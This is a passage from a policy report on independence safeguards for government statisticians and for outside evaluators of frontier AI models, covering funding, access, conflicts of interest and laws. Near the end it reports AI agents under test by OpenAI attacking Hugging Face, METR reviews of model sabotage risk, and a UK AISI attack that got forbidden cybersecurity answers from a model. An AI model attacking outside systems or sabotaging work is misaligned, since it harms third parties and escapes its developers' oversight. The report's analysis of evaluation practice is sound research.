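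The Office of Management and Budget (OMB) sets common rules for US statistical agencies in its statistical policy directives. Directive No. 1 covers the agencies' basic responsibilities, including their autonomy from the departments they belong to. Directive No. 3 covers the release of the most important economic figures, which currently number 36, according to Brookings' *Principal Federal Economic Indicators (PFEIs)*. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which calculates GDP, sets its release schedule at least a year ahead. The BEA said in 2004 that no policy official outside the bureau reviewed its estimates or press releases before publication.

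Directive No. 3 also bars the rest of the executive branch from commenting publicly just after a release, so that people can read the agency's own account before hearing from politicians. The wait was an hour under the 1985 rules, and the Office of Management and Budget (2024) cut it to 30 minutes. Axios' *The rule that silences the White House on economic data* (2022) reports that Air Force One sometimes left late under President Obama so that he could wait out the hour and comment on good jobs figures before leaving.

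The OMB is part of the Executive Office of the President, so a president's own staff write the rules on when the president may comment, and can relax them.

### Consulting users without giving them the decision

Statisticians would produce worse figures if they refused to talk to the government. Ministries hold tax and benefit records that can replace expensive surveys, and they know which figures they need to run a policy. At the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, statisticians work closely with policy staff to understand their needs but don't let those staff take part in producing the statistics, according to the department's *Statement of code compliance*.

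The Code requires statisticians to seek views from a range of users before they start, stop or change a statistic. They must then explain which needs they can and cannot meet, and report their decisions in an annual work programme. Ministries, academics, businesses and journalists can all argue for a change, and anyone can compare the request with the decision. Offices also take advice from standing panels. The ONS, for instance, has taken advice on consumer prices from a panel of technical experts and a panel of people who use the figures.

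Statisticians must also announce changes to their methods in advance and, where possible, recalculate earlier figures using the new method. Suppose an office improves its survey, and the published unemployment rate falls from 5.0 per cent last year to 4.7 per cent this year. A minister could claim credit for the fall. But if the office announced the change months earlier and recalculated last year's rate as 4.7 per cent, readers can see that the fall came from the new method.

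The regulator used the same approach for the Code itself. The Royal Statistical Society, the British professional body for statisticians, discussed the revision with the regulator at round tables in 2023 and 2024 and recognised several of its own suggestions in the proposals, according to its *New Code of Practice for Statistics incorporates RSS suggestions*. The regulator still chose the final text and released it on 30 October 2025, according to the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Refreshing the Code of Practice for Statistics*.

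Groups that are consulted don't always get their way. When the OMB proposed shortening the period of official silence after US releases, the American Economic Association's committee on economic statistics objected that the proposal barely discussed what might be lost. In its 2019 *Comments on Federal Register Notice FR Doc. 2019-07172 Filed 4-10-19*, the Council of Professional Associations on Federal Statistics argued that faster media made the full hour more important, because officials could now bypass journalists and speak directly to the public. The OMB shortened the period anyway. The comments are public, so anyone can judge whether the OMB had a good answer to them.

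Governments still have an important influence over which official statistics exist, because they largely pay for them. The Royal Statistical Society complained in *RSS responds to major review of UK Statistics Authority* that the government had insisted on putting its own needs ahead of the public's. A ministry that cannot alter an embarrassing figure may be able to prevent its collection by withholding funding.

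### The Chancellor's veto over the Retail Prices Index

For one British statistic, the Retail Prices Index (RPI), Parliament went beyond consultation and gave a minister a veto. The RPI is the country's oldest measure of inflation, and many contracts and pensions still use it. It has at times greatly overestimated inflation and at other times underestimated it, according to the UK Statistics Authority and HM Treasury's *Consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index Methodology*.

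The RPI has a well-known fault in how it averages some price changes. If two shops sell the same shirt for £10 and £20 and swap prices a year later, the first price rises by 100 per cent and the second falls by 50 per cent. The RPI's formula for some goods takes the simple average of those changes, which gives a rise of 25 per cent. A geometric mean, √(2 × 0.5) = 1, gives no change. If the shops swap back the following year, the simple average adds another 25 per cent, and an index that started at 100 reaches about 156, although both shops are charging their original prices.

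Correcting such a fault would lower the payments on index-linked gilts, government bonds whose payments rise with the RPI. A government that borrowed on those terms and then changed the index could save money at its lenders' expense. Section 21 of the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007 therefore requires the UK Statistics Authority to consult the Bank of England before changing the RPI's coverage or basic calculation. The Bank considers whether the change is "fundamental" and would be "materially detrimental" to holders of certain older index-linked gilts. If it thinks the change is both, the Authority needs the Chancellor's consent to proceed.

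In March 2019 the Authority proposed to stop publishing the RPI eventually and, until then, to calculate it with the methods of a better index, the CPIH (the consumer prices index including owner-occupiers' housing costs). The Treasury and the Authority consulted from March to August 2020 on whether to change the methods before 2030 and, if so, when. The last of the protected gilts matures in 2030, as the Chancellor told the Authority's chair in *A letter from Rishi Sunak to Sir David Norgrove (23 October 2020)*.

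On 25 November 2020, Sunak refused consent for any change before February 2030. He accepted that there were statistical arguments for the reform but wanted to limit its effect on gilt holders, according to the UK government's *A consultation on the Reform to Retail Prices Index (RPI) Methodology*. The Authority can make the change in February 2030 (LBC, *Inflation shake-up ‘kicked down the road’ to 2030*, 2020), nearly 11 years after it asked.

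The trustees of pension schemes at BT, Marks and Spencer and Ford tried to stop the reform in the High Court, in *BT Pension Scheme Trustees -v- UK Statistics Authority* (2022). They argued that the Act required the Authority to keep producing the RPI, and that the Authority had wrongly treated the effects on pensions as legally irrelevant. The judgment, published by The National Archives, mentions an estimate that the change would cost those affected around 4 to 9 per cent of their lifetime benefits, with women losing more on average. The judge dismissed the claim in September 2022.

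This veto has good safeguards. The Bank decides whether the test applies, so a Chancellor cannot block a change just because he dislikes it. The veto expires when the gilts do, and Sunak had to refuse in public and give a reason. He also had little to gain from refusing, because a lower RPI would have cut the government's interest bill. But the decision depended on bondholders' interests, and everyone else whose payments follow the RPI has to live with an index that its own producer wants to replace. Consultation alone can also preserve a bad method. In 2013, after hearing from users who valued continuity, the National Statistician left the RPI's faulty formula in place and introduced a corrected index alongside it. She could have decided otherwise, and if the law had not required a minister's permission, her successors could have reopened the question on their own.

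### Should ministers see the figures before everyone else?

Pre-release access lets selected people see a finished figure before publication. They can no longer change it, but they can prepare a favourable explanation, schedule a distracting announcement, or pass the figure to someone who trades on it.

The UK Statistics Authority's *Pre-release access* explains that British ministers set the rules on their own early access to official statistics, by order under the 2007 Act. The Pre-release Access to Official Statistics Order 2008 limits early access to 24 hours. An official may grant longer access only in exceptional circumstances, if the likely public benefit significantly outweighs the damage to public trust. The Authority, which had to enforce these rules, soon asked for a limit of three hours. Its chair, Sir Michael Scholar, complained that 24 hours contained "too many dark hours",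 according to Research Live's *Stats Authority calls for cut to ministers’ early access to official figures*.

Even so, the number of people who saw GDP figures early grew from ten or eleven in 2006–2009 to around 50 in 2015–2017. Kurov, Sancetta and Wolfe (2022) obtained these counts through a freedom of information request while researching *Drift Begone! Release Policies and Preannouncement Informed Trading*, a paper on trading before British releases.

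John Pullinger, then National Statistician, tightened the ONS's procedures in March 2017 but decided within months that this had not worked. In his *Letter from John Pullinger to Sir David Norgrove 15 June 2017*, he concluded that the damage pre-release access did to trust outweighed its benefit, and said that the ONS would end it on 1 July. He also mentioned a letter to *The Times* from 114 academics and other experts. Norgrove, by then the Authority's chair, replied the same day in his *Letter from Sir David Norgrove to John Pullinger 15 June 2017* that ministers should not see statistics before Parliament and the public. Pullinger could end early access without a change in the law because the Order permits it but does not require statisticians to grant it.

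The ONS still makes exceptions and publishes them. Its list includes letters up to March 2026, many of them granting early access to figures to the Bank of England, which sometimes has to set interest rates very close to a release. Outsiders can use the list to ask whether each exception was necessary.

Other departments kept the old practice of granting early access. The UK government's *Pre-release access list* (2026) gives the Prime Minister, political advisers and communications staff 24 hours' early access to one set of official statistics. Its *Pre release access* (2026) gives ministers and others at the Ministry of Justice up to five days' early access to a study of probation and addiction treatment.

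DCMS's *Release Practice Policy* (2026) defends early access because ministers have to answer questions about policies for which they are democratically responsible. A minister who has not had time to read a complicated release may give a wrong answer, which could do harm if the question is about a health risk or a benefit. The OBR sends the Treasury a near-final report for a similar reason. This argument supports a short briefing for the few people who have to speak, but only weakly supports giving press officers a whole day. Ministers have had to respond to inflation and GDP figures without a day's early access since 2017.

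In August 2026 the Royal Statistical Society told the First Secretary of State in a letter that ministers who followed the Code would end the practice in their departments. Earlier ministers had told the Society that the government would review it internally. The ONS stopped giving journalists secure advance briefings in 2020, when it moved its market-sensitive releases from 9.30am to 7am. In *James Benford to Ed Humpherson*, a letter from the ONS to the regulator, Benford wrote that the ONS will consider before the end of 2026 whether to bring the briefings back.

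In the United States, the president can see the main economic figures before their release, through the chair of the Council of Economic Advisers. In June 2018, about an hour before the employment figures came out, President Trump wrote on Twitter that he was looking forward to them. He gave no number, but traders reasonably and correctly guessed that the news was good.

### Trading before British releases

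If figures leak during early access, somebody can profit by trading before the public knows them. Kurov and colleagues looked for signs of this in pound-dollar futures prices from January 2012 to December 2019, a period that covers the years before and after early access ended in July 2017.

Markets normally react only to the part of a figure they did not expect. The researchers measured the "surprise" in each release, the published figure minus the median of professional forecasts, and scaled it to allow comparison between different statistics. They then checked whether the pound had begun to move in the direction of the surprise during the 90 minutes before publication. Six of the ten British releases they studied moved the market. The table gives the average movements in the period before the 2017 change, for a surprise of one standard deviation. A basis point is a hundredth of a per cent.

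| Release | Did officials see it early? | Total move (basis points) | Move before publication | Share before publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail sales | Yes | 22.4 | 10.4 | 46% |
| Consumer prices | Yes | 14.6 | 7.2 | 50% |
| Industrial production | Yes | 11.5 | 3.5 | 30% |
| GDP | Yes | 6.2 | None detected | n/a |
| Manufacturing survey (private) | No | 11.1 | None detected | n/a |
| Construction survey (private) | No | 4.0 | None detected | n/a |

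For the first three releases, an average of about 42 per cent of the total movement came before publication, mostly in the last half-hour. After July 2017, early movement in the four official releases fell by about 94 per cent, and the remainder was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The market's reaction at the moment of publication grew by 32 per cent. Over the same period, reactions to the two private surveys shrank by 47 per cent, so a general increase in the market's sensitivity to British news does not explain the change. Reactions to American releases also shrank. The researchers separately checked that the 2016 Brexit referendum had not caused the result.

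This is good evidence that ending early access reduced informed trading, although nobody observed a leak. Traders can also forecast a figure unusually well from public data or private sources such as satellite images, but Kurov and colleagues point out that such traders would have had no reason to stop in July 2017.

Some evidence fits the leak explanation less well. Around 50 people saw GDP early, yet the pound did not drift before GDP releases. In the United States, far fewer officials had early access, but Kurov, Sancetta and colleagues (2019) found early movement before nine of 20 market-moving releases in *Price Drift Before U.S. Macroeconomic News*. That movement made up about 40 per cent of the total price change, much as in Britain, so early access for ministers cannot be the only source of such trading. The British study also had only about 30 monthly releases of each statistic after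 the change, and its margin of error does not rule out early movement of up to roughly a third of the old size.

### The dismissal of the US labour statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that employers had added 73,000 jobs in July. It also cut its estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000. Hours later, President Trump ordered the dismissal of the bureau's commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, whom the Senate had confirmed the year before.

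Trump said the figures were rigged to make him and the Republicans look bad, but offered no evidence. He also accused the bureau of inflating job numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent. Kevin Hassett, his chief economic adviser, pointed to the size of the revisions and said the president wanted his own people at the bureau to make its numbers more transparent and reliable.

William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless. He and other former officials explained that the commissioner does not collect or calculate the figures and sees them only once they are final. Revisions are routine because the bureau publishes its first estimate before all the employers in its survey have replied, then updates it twice as more answers arrive. In August 2024, less than three months before the election, the bureau also announced that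 it had probably overestimated employment by 818,000, which an agency trying to help the Democrats would have been unlikely to do.

Hassett had a point about reliability, because fewer employers answer the survey than used to and large revisions make the first estimate less useful. These problems are a reason to improve the survey or spend more on it, but they do not show that anyone falsified the results.

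Directive No. 3 did not protect McEntarfer, although everyone appears to have followed it that day. The bureau published on schedule, and the president waited well over 30 minutes before commenting. But the president can end the commissioner's four-year term early, and nothing in the directives stops him from doing so because he dislikes a number.

The bureau kept its methods after the dismissal, at least at first. In September 2025 it published a preliminary estimate that it had overstated employment by 911,000 in the year to March, which suggests it had not started hiding bad news. The Senate's power over appointments also mattered. Trump nominated E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the bureau, but withdrew his name after economists from both sides of politics objected. The longer-term danger is that McEntarfer's dismissal could influence a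 future commissioner choosing between two defensible methods, and outsiders may never learn whether it did.

The European code's rule on removals gives statisticians formal protection, but a government can punish them in other ways. Andreas Georgiou took over the Greek statistical office in 2010 and revised the previous year's budget deficit upwards, and the EU's statistical office accepted his figures. Greek prosecutors pursued him for years, and in 2017 a court convicted him of breach of duty for sending the figures to the EU without first putting them to a vote of his office's board. Georgiou had refused to hold a vote because, under the European code, the decision was his.

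## What do current standards and laws require of AI evaluators?

Written rules protect AI evaluators much less than they protect government statisticians. The main standard for AI evaluators is voluntary and applies to them, not to developers. Developers have published their own guidance on working with outsiders. A few governments have passed laws, but the main duties under American law start in 2028 or later.

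### AEF-1, heading by heading

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of independent evaluation organisations. Transluce's *AI Evaluator Forum*, the invitation to its public launch, listed speakers from METR, SecureBio and the research institute RAND, among others. The forum's standard, AEF-1 (2025), has five headings: access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and sensitive information. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, explains in its *Principles and Practices for Model Assessment* how it meets the standard under each heading.

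The standard's section on access requires an evaluator to obtain enough access and resources for the job. SecureBio tests versions as close as possible to the one the developer will release, with the same tools, reasoning settings and safeguards. It also asks for versions without safety filters or safety training. It tells readers which versions it had, and it says in its public report if it thinks its access was too limited to assess something. Disclosure is the only remedy, because a developer that has not adopted the standard can refuse any of these requests. SecureBio had four days with OpenAI's Astra, which shows that the standard can do little when a developer is in a hurry.

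SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and takes no money from others, and every public report states whether the developer paid. It never accepts funding that depends on the results, and it lets no developer control its work financially or organisationally. It discloses other conflicts of interest under a separate policy. It does not promise to publish how much a developer paid, or what share of its income comes from each company, although those figures would reveal more about how financially dependent it is on a client.

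SecureBio controls its methods, its analysis and the wording of its public reports. Developers see these reports before publication and can point out confidential business information for removal. Developers can also summarise SecureBio's results in their own words in their system cards. SecureBio therefore publishes a separate report or statement where it considers disclosure appropriate, so that a company cannot present the findings out of context.

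An evaluator's contracts can also conflict with its promise of autonomy. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes extracts from agreements that require outside assessors to get OpenAI's written approval for publications. These agreements treat anything an assessor discovers by using an unreleased model as OpenAI's confidential information. OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the extracts do not limit its approval to those two grounds.

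The transparency heading covers what readers need to interpret a result. SecureBio lists the tests it ran, the software and settings it used, the results, the model versions it tested and how long it had access to them. If the time or access was inadequate, it explains how that probably affected its judgment of the risk. It also plans to state which tests it keeps private, which it shares with collaborators and which anyone can use.

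The final heading, on sensitive information, covers two reasons for withholding material. The first is that biological details may help somebody cause harm. SecureBio decides which details to withhold by using a reference set of material that models should refuse to provide and by consulting academics, civil society groups and governments. The second is to protect a developer's intellectual property. Developers cannot remove results for being unfavourable. When SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. This takes little effort and is useful to readers, who cannot see the redacted material themselves.

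### What SecureBio keeps from developers

SecureBio goes beyond AEF-1 in protecting its tests from the companies whose models it tests. It keeps a held-out set that it shares with nobody outside the organisation, and it regularly tests models on that set. It also puts "canary strings" in its tests. These are unusual sequences of characters that make it easier to find copies of a test on the internet or in a model's training data.

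SecureBio does not give companies the solutions or scoring information for its other private tests, and it reports only summary statistics. A company then learns how concerning its model is, but not which answers to suppress.

SecureBio's terms also forbid companies from training on any part of its tests. SecureBio claims its procedures would prevent harmful misuse even if a company broke the contract, and it reserves the right to change or refuse an evaluation if the protections are inadequate. A verbal promise, such as the one OpenAI gave Epoch about FrontierMath, protects an evaluator much less.

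These protections make it hard for the developer to point out broken tasks, so SecureBio has to find them itself or ask other experts. It promises to publish corrections when it discovers errors.

Secrecy also depends on whether the developer records the questions. OpenAI says it has provided "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it keeps no such record, but does not say who decides when an evaluator needs it.

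### The industry's account of scope and method

Developers describe outside testing as a supplement to their own work. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, sorts outside assessments by what they do for the developer. The publication describes members' practices but does not set rules for them.

| Purpose | Who sets the method | Example |
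|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | The developer; the outsider checks the work | Re-running a test whose result fell just below a danger threshold |
| Robustness | The outsider | METR applying its own tasks to measure autonomous abilities |
| Supplementation | The outsider, for the developer's internal use | A biosecurity specialist designing a test that the company lacks the expertise to write |

An outsider therefore has the most freedom over method in robustness work. But the developer decides which kind of assessment to commission, when, and in how much depth. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that limited confirmation may be enough for a model far from a danger threshold, and that a model close to one might benefit from independent methods as well. This is a sensible way to use scarce experts, but it lets the developer's own estimate of the danger determine how closely outsiders examine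 the model. A developer that has badly underestimated the danger may get only a light check of the tests that led to its mistake.

The forum wants assessors to receive "only the minimum information necessary". For open-ended testing, it thinks a representative version of the model and existing documents may be enough, and that a version with limited safety training could "potentially" help. SecureBio routinely asks for such a version. The forum also says a company's own staff could carry out open-ended assessments if they are sufficiently independent of the teams responsible for testing and safeguards. Such staff would not be third parties in the ordinary sense.

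Early contact can also let outsiders influence a developer's design. The forum notes that reviews of a developer's methods are most valuable while the design can still change. OpenAI commissioned such a review before it released the weights of its gpt-oss models, for a test of how dangerous the models could become if somebody maliciously fine-tuned them. Few outsiders had the infrastructure to run that experiment, so OpenAI ran it and asked outsiders to review the method and results over several weeks. Their comments changed the final procedure. OpenAI published which recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others, so readers can compare the advice with the decision, much as they can when a statistical office consults its users. But OpenAI had chosen the question, and the reviewers advised on its test instead of designing their own.

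OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (29 May 2026) gives evaluators more say over method. It asks them to state the claim they are testing and choose a suitable "harness", OpenAI's word for a model's scaffold, including its prompts and tools. To estimate the most a model can do, evaluators should use the strongest credible set-up. To compare several models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same. To test safeguards, they should imitate the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could mount.

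The choice of token budget can change results substantially. In one set of UK AISI cybersecurity tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 per cent, and performance was still rising at the larger budget. OpenAI concludes that evaluators should describe a result as a lower bound when performance is still rising. This advice runs against OpenAI's commercial interest in low scores for dangerous capabilities, which makes its offer of guidance on elicitation easier to trust.

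The playbook also asks evaluators of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline test through OpenAI's Codex software, which guards against poor tools. OpenAI suggests that evaluators could also use the open-source version of Codex as common software for comparing different companies' models. Evaluators should be more careful with these comparisons, because OpenAI may have tuned its models to work well with Codex, and that alone could make rivals' models look weaker.

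Developers sometimes supply the test material too. When UK AISI tested the cybersecurity safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, OpenAI provided the malicious requests the model was supposed to refuse. UK AISI's experts devised their own attack, used Codex to build software that repeated it automatically, and got forbidden answers across all the requests. OpenAI's involvement did not prevent an unfavourable result. But if the attack had failed, readers would have needed to know whether OpenAI's list was a fair sample of what criminals might ask.

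The playbook has no rules about funding or conflicts of interest, and the Frontier Model Forum leaves "sustainable funding models" to future work. Together they give useful guidance on running a valid test, but they do little to stop an evaluator from choosing a test because it is convenient.

### Shares and side business

According to Kalkar and colleagues, AEF-1 bars people from evaluating a company in which they or an immediate family member hold direct equity. The rule applies to individuals, including lead evaluators, so an organisation can replace a lead evaluator who owns shares and continue the work.

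If a lead evaluator owned $400,000 of shares in a developer, and a critical report would delay a release and reduce the company's value by 5 per cent, publishing the report would cost the evaluator $20,000. Former employees of AI companies often hold such shares, so a strict rule against owning shares in the developer being evaluated excludes some well-qualified people. But a conflict this direct is hard for readers to ignore, and the person can usually evaluate another company's models.

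As Kalkar and colleagues describe it, the rule covers equity in the company under evaluation. It does not seem to cover shares in a competitor, even though a shareholder might gain from an unfairly harsh report. The phrase "direct equity" also seems to exclude indirect holdings, such as shares in an investment fund that owns part of the developer. Disclosure could cover some of these cases, and *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators disclose relevant financial, professional and personal conflicts, as financial auditing firms must.

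Other business with a developer can create a larger conflict of interest than owning its shares, because it affects the whole evaluating organisation. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which the US Congress passed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, bars financial auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. An auditor might otherwise be lenient with a client to protect a more lucrative consulting contract. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar rule to stop AI evaluators from selling advice or repairs to the companies they evaluate. An evaluator that found a weakness and then sold the fix would have a reason to exaggerate the weakness and later to declare the fix a success. Such a rule would not obviously cover Accenture's work promoting Anthropic's tools to other companies, which is a different kind of business tie.

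### Who pays the evaluator

Evaluators need money for staff and computing power, and each source makes them dependent on somebody.

| Source | Dependence it removes | Dependence it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Fee from the developer | On donors and public budgets | On repeat business and the developer's access |
| Payment of costs only | On profit from the developer | On payments that keep staff employed, and on access |
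| Free model access and credits | On cash for computing power | On the developer's continued generosity |
| Philanthropy | On developers' fees | On donors' priorities and on access |
| Voluntary industry pool | On a single paying company | On companies' willingness to keep contributing |
| Compulsory levy | On the developer's choice of evaluator and willingness to pay | On the body that distributes the money, and on access unless the law guarantees it |

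OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as direct payment, credits for using its models, or both, though some decline it. No payment depends on the results, and SecureBio has the same rule. This removes the most direct financial pressure, but an evaluator may still want its contract renewed. Suppose a company pays an evaluator $200,000 for each of four evaluations a year. If a harsh report would reduce the chance of renewal from 90 to 60 per cent, the evaluator's expected income next year falls by $240,000 (30 per cent of $800,000), which is more than the guaranteed fee for the current evaluation.

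Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they were selling, and a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could try another. This gave agencies a reason to be generous, and many securities built on risky mortgages received top ratings. AI developers also choose among evaluators, although an evaluator with rare expertise or an established name is harder to replace than a rating agency was.

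An evaluator that charges only enough to cover its costs, as SecureBio does in some engagements, makes no profit but still depends on the income. If an organisation hires five biologists for paid assessments, it has to find their salaries elsewhere when the assessments stop.

Free access and credits can make an evaluator dependent on the company whose models it tests, though they may look less compromising than cash. The company can stop providing them at any time, and its credits work only on its own models. METR also uses free access for its own research, so a dispute over one evaluation could disrupt unrelated work. Still, evaluators can hardly do without this support if a thorough test takes 100 million tokens.

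An evaluator funded by donations, as METR is, does not need to please a client. But donations cannot solve the problem of access. Open Philanthropy, a large funder, warned in a call for proposals on testing AI capabilities that outside evaluators' access is already significantly limited and that stricter security will probably make it harder to get. Donors also have their own views about which risks matter, and some may have investments in or ties to AI companies, so an evaluator with one main donor should disclose that relationship as carefully as it would a client's fee.

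Brundage and colleagues set a goal that access and finances remain secure whatever the evaluators find. Funding reform can secure only the finances, because developers would still control access.

### Pooled funds and levies

Kalkar and colleagues propose that the law require AI companies to pay fees into a pool in advance, based on the complexity of the evaluations they need. A separate fund administrator would collect the money, then select and pay a qualified evaluator for each job. Companies and evaluators would have no role in governing the administrator, and a publicly accountable body would approve its budget. Part of the fund would be reserved for repeating tests and investigating incidents, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use. Another part would help new evaluators enter the field.

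Several existing bodies work roughly this way. Public companies and securities dealers pay compulsory fees to the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees American auditors, and the Securities and Exchange Commission approves the board's budget. Drug companies have paid fees towards the US Food and Drug Administration's reviews of their products since 1992. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US Environmental Protection Agency and vehicle manufacturers. Separate committees commission and review its research, so no committee judges work that it chose.

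Voluntary pools are easier to start but less secure. Meta put $130 million into an irrevocable trust to pay for the first six years of its Oversight Board, where users can appeal against decisions to remove content. Separate trustees must consent before anyone ends a board member's contract, which protects a member who criticises Meta. But the trust needs further contributions from Meta, so the company could still let the board run out of money. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* argues for setting up trusted assessors of AI before a disaster forces governments to act. Its model is Germany's TÜV inspection bodies, which grew out of associations that inspected steam boilers.

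A compulsory levy separates the evaluator's income from the developer's opinion of its work better than the other arrangements do. But only a few companies build the most advanced models, so they would provide most of the money and would probably lobby over the levy's terms. American drug companies, for instance, regularly negotiate with the government over their fees and review deadlines. Evaluators would also have to please the fund administrator, which might prefer cheap and predictable tests. That seems a smaller danger than having to please the company under evaluation, provided the administrator must explain its choices publicly.

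Under a less ambitious arrangement, Britain's Financial Conduct Authority can order an independent review of a financial firm at the firm's expense, and either appoint the reviewer itself or let the firm do so. When the regulator appoints the reviewer, the firm still pays but cannot pick a lenient one. Who chooses an evaluator may therefore matter more than who pays for the evaluation.

### The EU Code of Practice

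The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, but does not require them to hire outside evaluators. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published on 10 July 2025, goes further. Signing is voluntary, but a company that does not sign has to show in some other way that it complies with the Act.

Under the Code's safety and security chapter, signatories have independent external evaluators test their models for systemic risks, in addition to running their own tests. The two main exceptions are when a signatory's model is similar to one already shown to be safe, and when the signatory searched early for qualified evaluators but found none. A signatory that finds no evaluators must account for the added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The second exception is reasonable while the field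 has only a few dozen organisations, but it gives companies less reason to help the field grow.

In broad terms, the Code counts evaluators as independent if they do not depend on the company financially or operationally and the company does not control their conclusions. People could still disagree about when an ordinary fee becomes financial dependence. Evaluators also need relevant expertise and adequate information security, and they must agree to protect commercial secrets.

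Signatories must give evaluators adequate access, information, time and other resources. As a guide, the Code suggests at least 20 business days for most risks and methods, including time to design, run and analyse the tests. It does not define adequate access, a gap that Charnock and colleagues' access levels are meant to fill. Signatories also agree not to store or analyse the inputs and outputs of outside tests without the evaluators' permission. This may be the most valuable term in the Code for an evaluator with secret questions, although compliance is hard to check from outside.

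The Commission has separate powers under the Act to evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. These evaluators would not need the developer's invitation, so their position is much stronger than that of an evaluator relying on the Code.

### Illinois and California

As of October 2026, according to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois had made outside audits compulsory, while California had set up a way to officially recognise evaluators but did not require developers to use them.

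| Law | Enacted | What it requires | Deadline or start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | Large frontier developers must undergo an independent audit of catastrophic risks every year | 2028 |
| California SB 813 | September 2026 | Organisations seeking official status as an independent verification organisation must obtain it from the state | 2028 |
| California AB 1405 | September 2026 | AI auditors must register with the state | 2029 |

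Under the Illinois law, auditors must be "competent" and "financially independent" of frontier companies. Kalkar and colleagues found that the law names no authority to decide who qualifies. The requirement's effect therefore depends largely on how companies, auditors and perhaps courts interpret "financially independent". If the term only rules out shares and a say in ownership, a developer could still choose and pay its auditor every year. If it also rules out dependence on fees, someone else may have to pay the auditor.

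Under California's SB 813, evaluators apply to the state's Government Operations Agency for approval and must demonstrate expertise, independence and documented methods. But no developer, or anyone else who uses or operates an AI system, has to hire an approved evaluator. Approval could still become important if customers, insurers or other states start to ask for it. The companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors, which should make it easier to see who is doing this work.

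Other states are trying smaller schemes. Connecticut started a pilot in May 2026 that can approve up to five verification organisations, and companies that pass can use the result as supporting evidence in civil cases. An Ohio bill introduced in December 2025 would let the state revoke an evaluator's licence if the evaluator lost its independence or its methods became obsolete. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require organisations licensed through the Department of Commerce to assess the largest developers every six months.

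Developers can influence the scope of evaluations through these laws as well as through contracts. Kalkar and colleagues describe a draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress, under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent risk of a catastrophe, such as one that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. They object that such thresholds draw evaluators away from more common harms. This objection is reasonable for AI systems that screen job applicants or decide benefits, but weaker for evaluations of biological weapons risks, where even a small chance of a catastrophe deserves close attention.

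### Rules on contact during design

The Illinois and California provisions that Kalkar and colleagues summarize concern who may evaluate, how often, and with what qualifications. None of them regulates what a developer and an evaluator may discuss while designing a test, so an auditor could meet all of them and still let the developer choose the tasks.

The EU Code obliges signatories to give evaluators information and enough time to design their tests, but it does not regulate how a developer may respond to a draft design. A signatory can suggest settings or object to tasks without anyone having to publish the exchange.

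AEF-1 sensibly leaves the choice of methods to the evaluator, but it gives readers little information about who influenced that choice. SecureBio promises to disclose its funding, settings and access, but makes no such promise about its conversations with developers. OpenAI, itself a developer, goes slightly further in its playbook, which recommends that reports on a model's strongest capabilities describe the elicitation guidance the evaluator used. An evaluator that followed this advice and named the source of the guidance would reveal at least one way the developer had influenced the test.

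Kalkar and colleagues propose a fuller set of rules. Before testing, the evaluator would record a plan stating the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence needed, and would later document and justify any changes. It would also record each request for further information, with the reason and the effect on the assessment. If the company objected, it would have to offer an alternative, and a neutral arbitrator would make a binding decision.

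Under the EU's Digital Services Act, researchers who request data from large online platforms must show that the data is necessary and proportionate to their purpose. Platforms can ask for changes to the request by proposing other data or another means of access. A similar rule for AI would create a written record of disputes over access. That record would not include an engineer's informal remark that a task seemed unrealistic, unless the evaluator also had to record suggestions about the design.

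## What terms have evaluators obtained from AI developers so far?

Few binding rules apply to evaluators and developers yet, so an evaluator's terms depend mostly on what it can negotiate. METR discloses more of its terms than most evaluators, and its reports describe four engagements in 2025 and 2026. Other evaluators may have obtained better or worse terms.

In 2025, METR reviewed Anthropic's argument that its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models posed little risk of sabotage, meaning harmful actions a model takes on its own that contribute to a later catastrophe. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (METR, 2025) sets out the terms of that review. METR (2026) did a similar review for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The *Frontier Risk Report* covered four companies at once. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI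 models. OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, investigate, and they published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026).

| | Anthropic sabotage report, 2025 | Claude Opus 4.6 report, early 2026 | Frontier Risk Report, early 2026 | OpenAI inquiry, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who set the questions | Anthropic asked for comments on its argument and redactions; METR added questions | Anthropic supplied the claims; METR added questions | METR | METR, Redwood and OpenAI agreed seven; OpenAI set the dates covered |
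| Access | Unredacted report, internal review, sample test data, checklist answers, one employee interview | Unredacted report, and answers to questions on more than two dozen points | Each company's most capable internal model, its raw reasoning, and internal information | About 1,300 transcripts, the agents' messages to each other, nine researchers; not the main model |
| Time | About ten weeks | About three weeks | Four-week assessment window | Six days on site, over about two and a half weeks |
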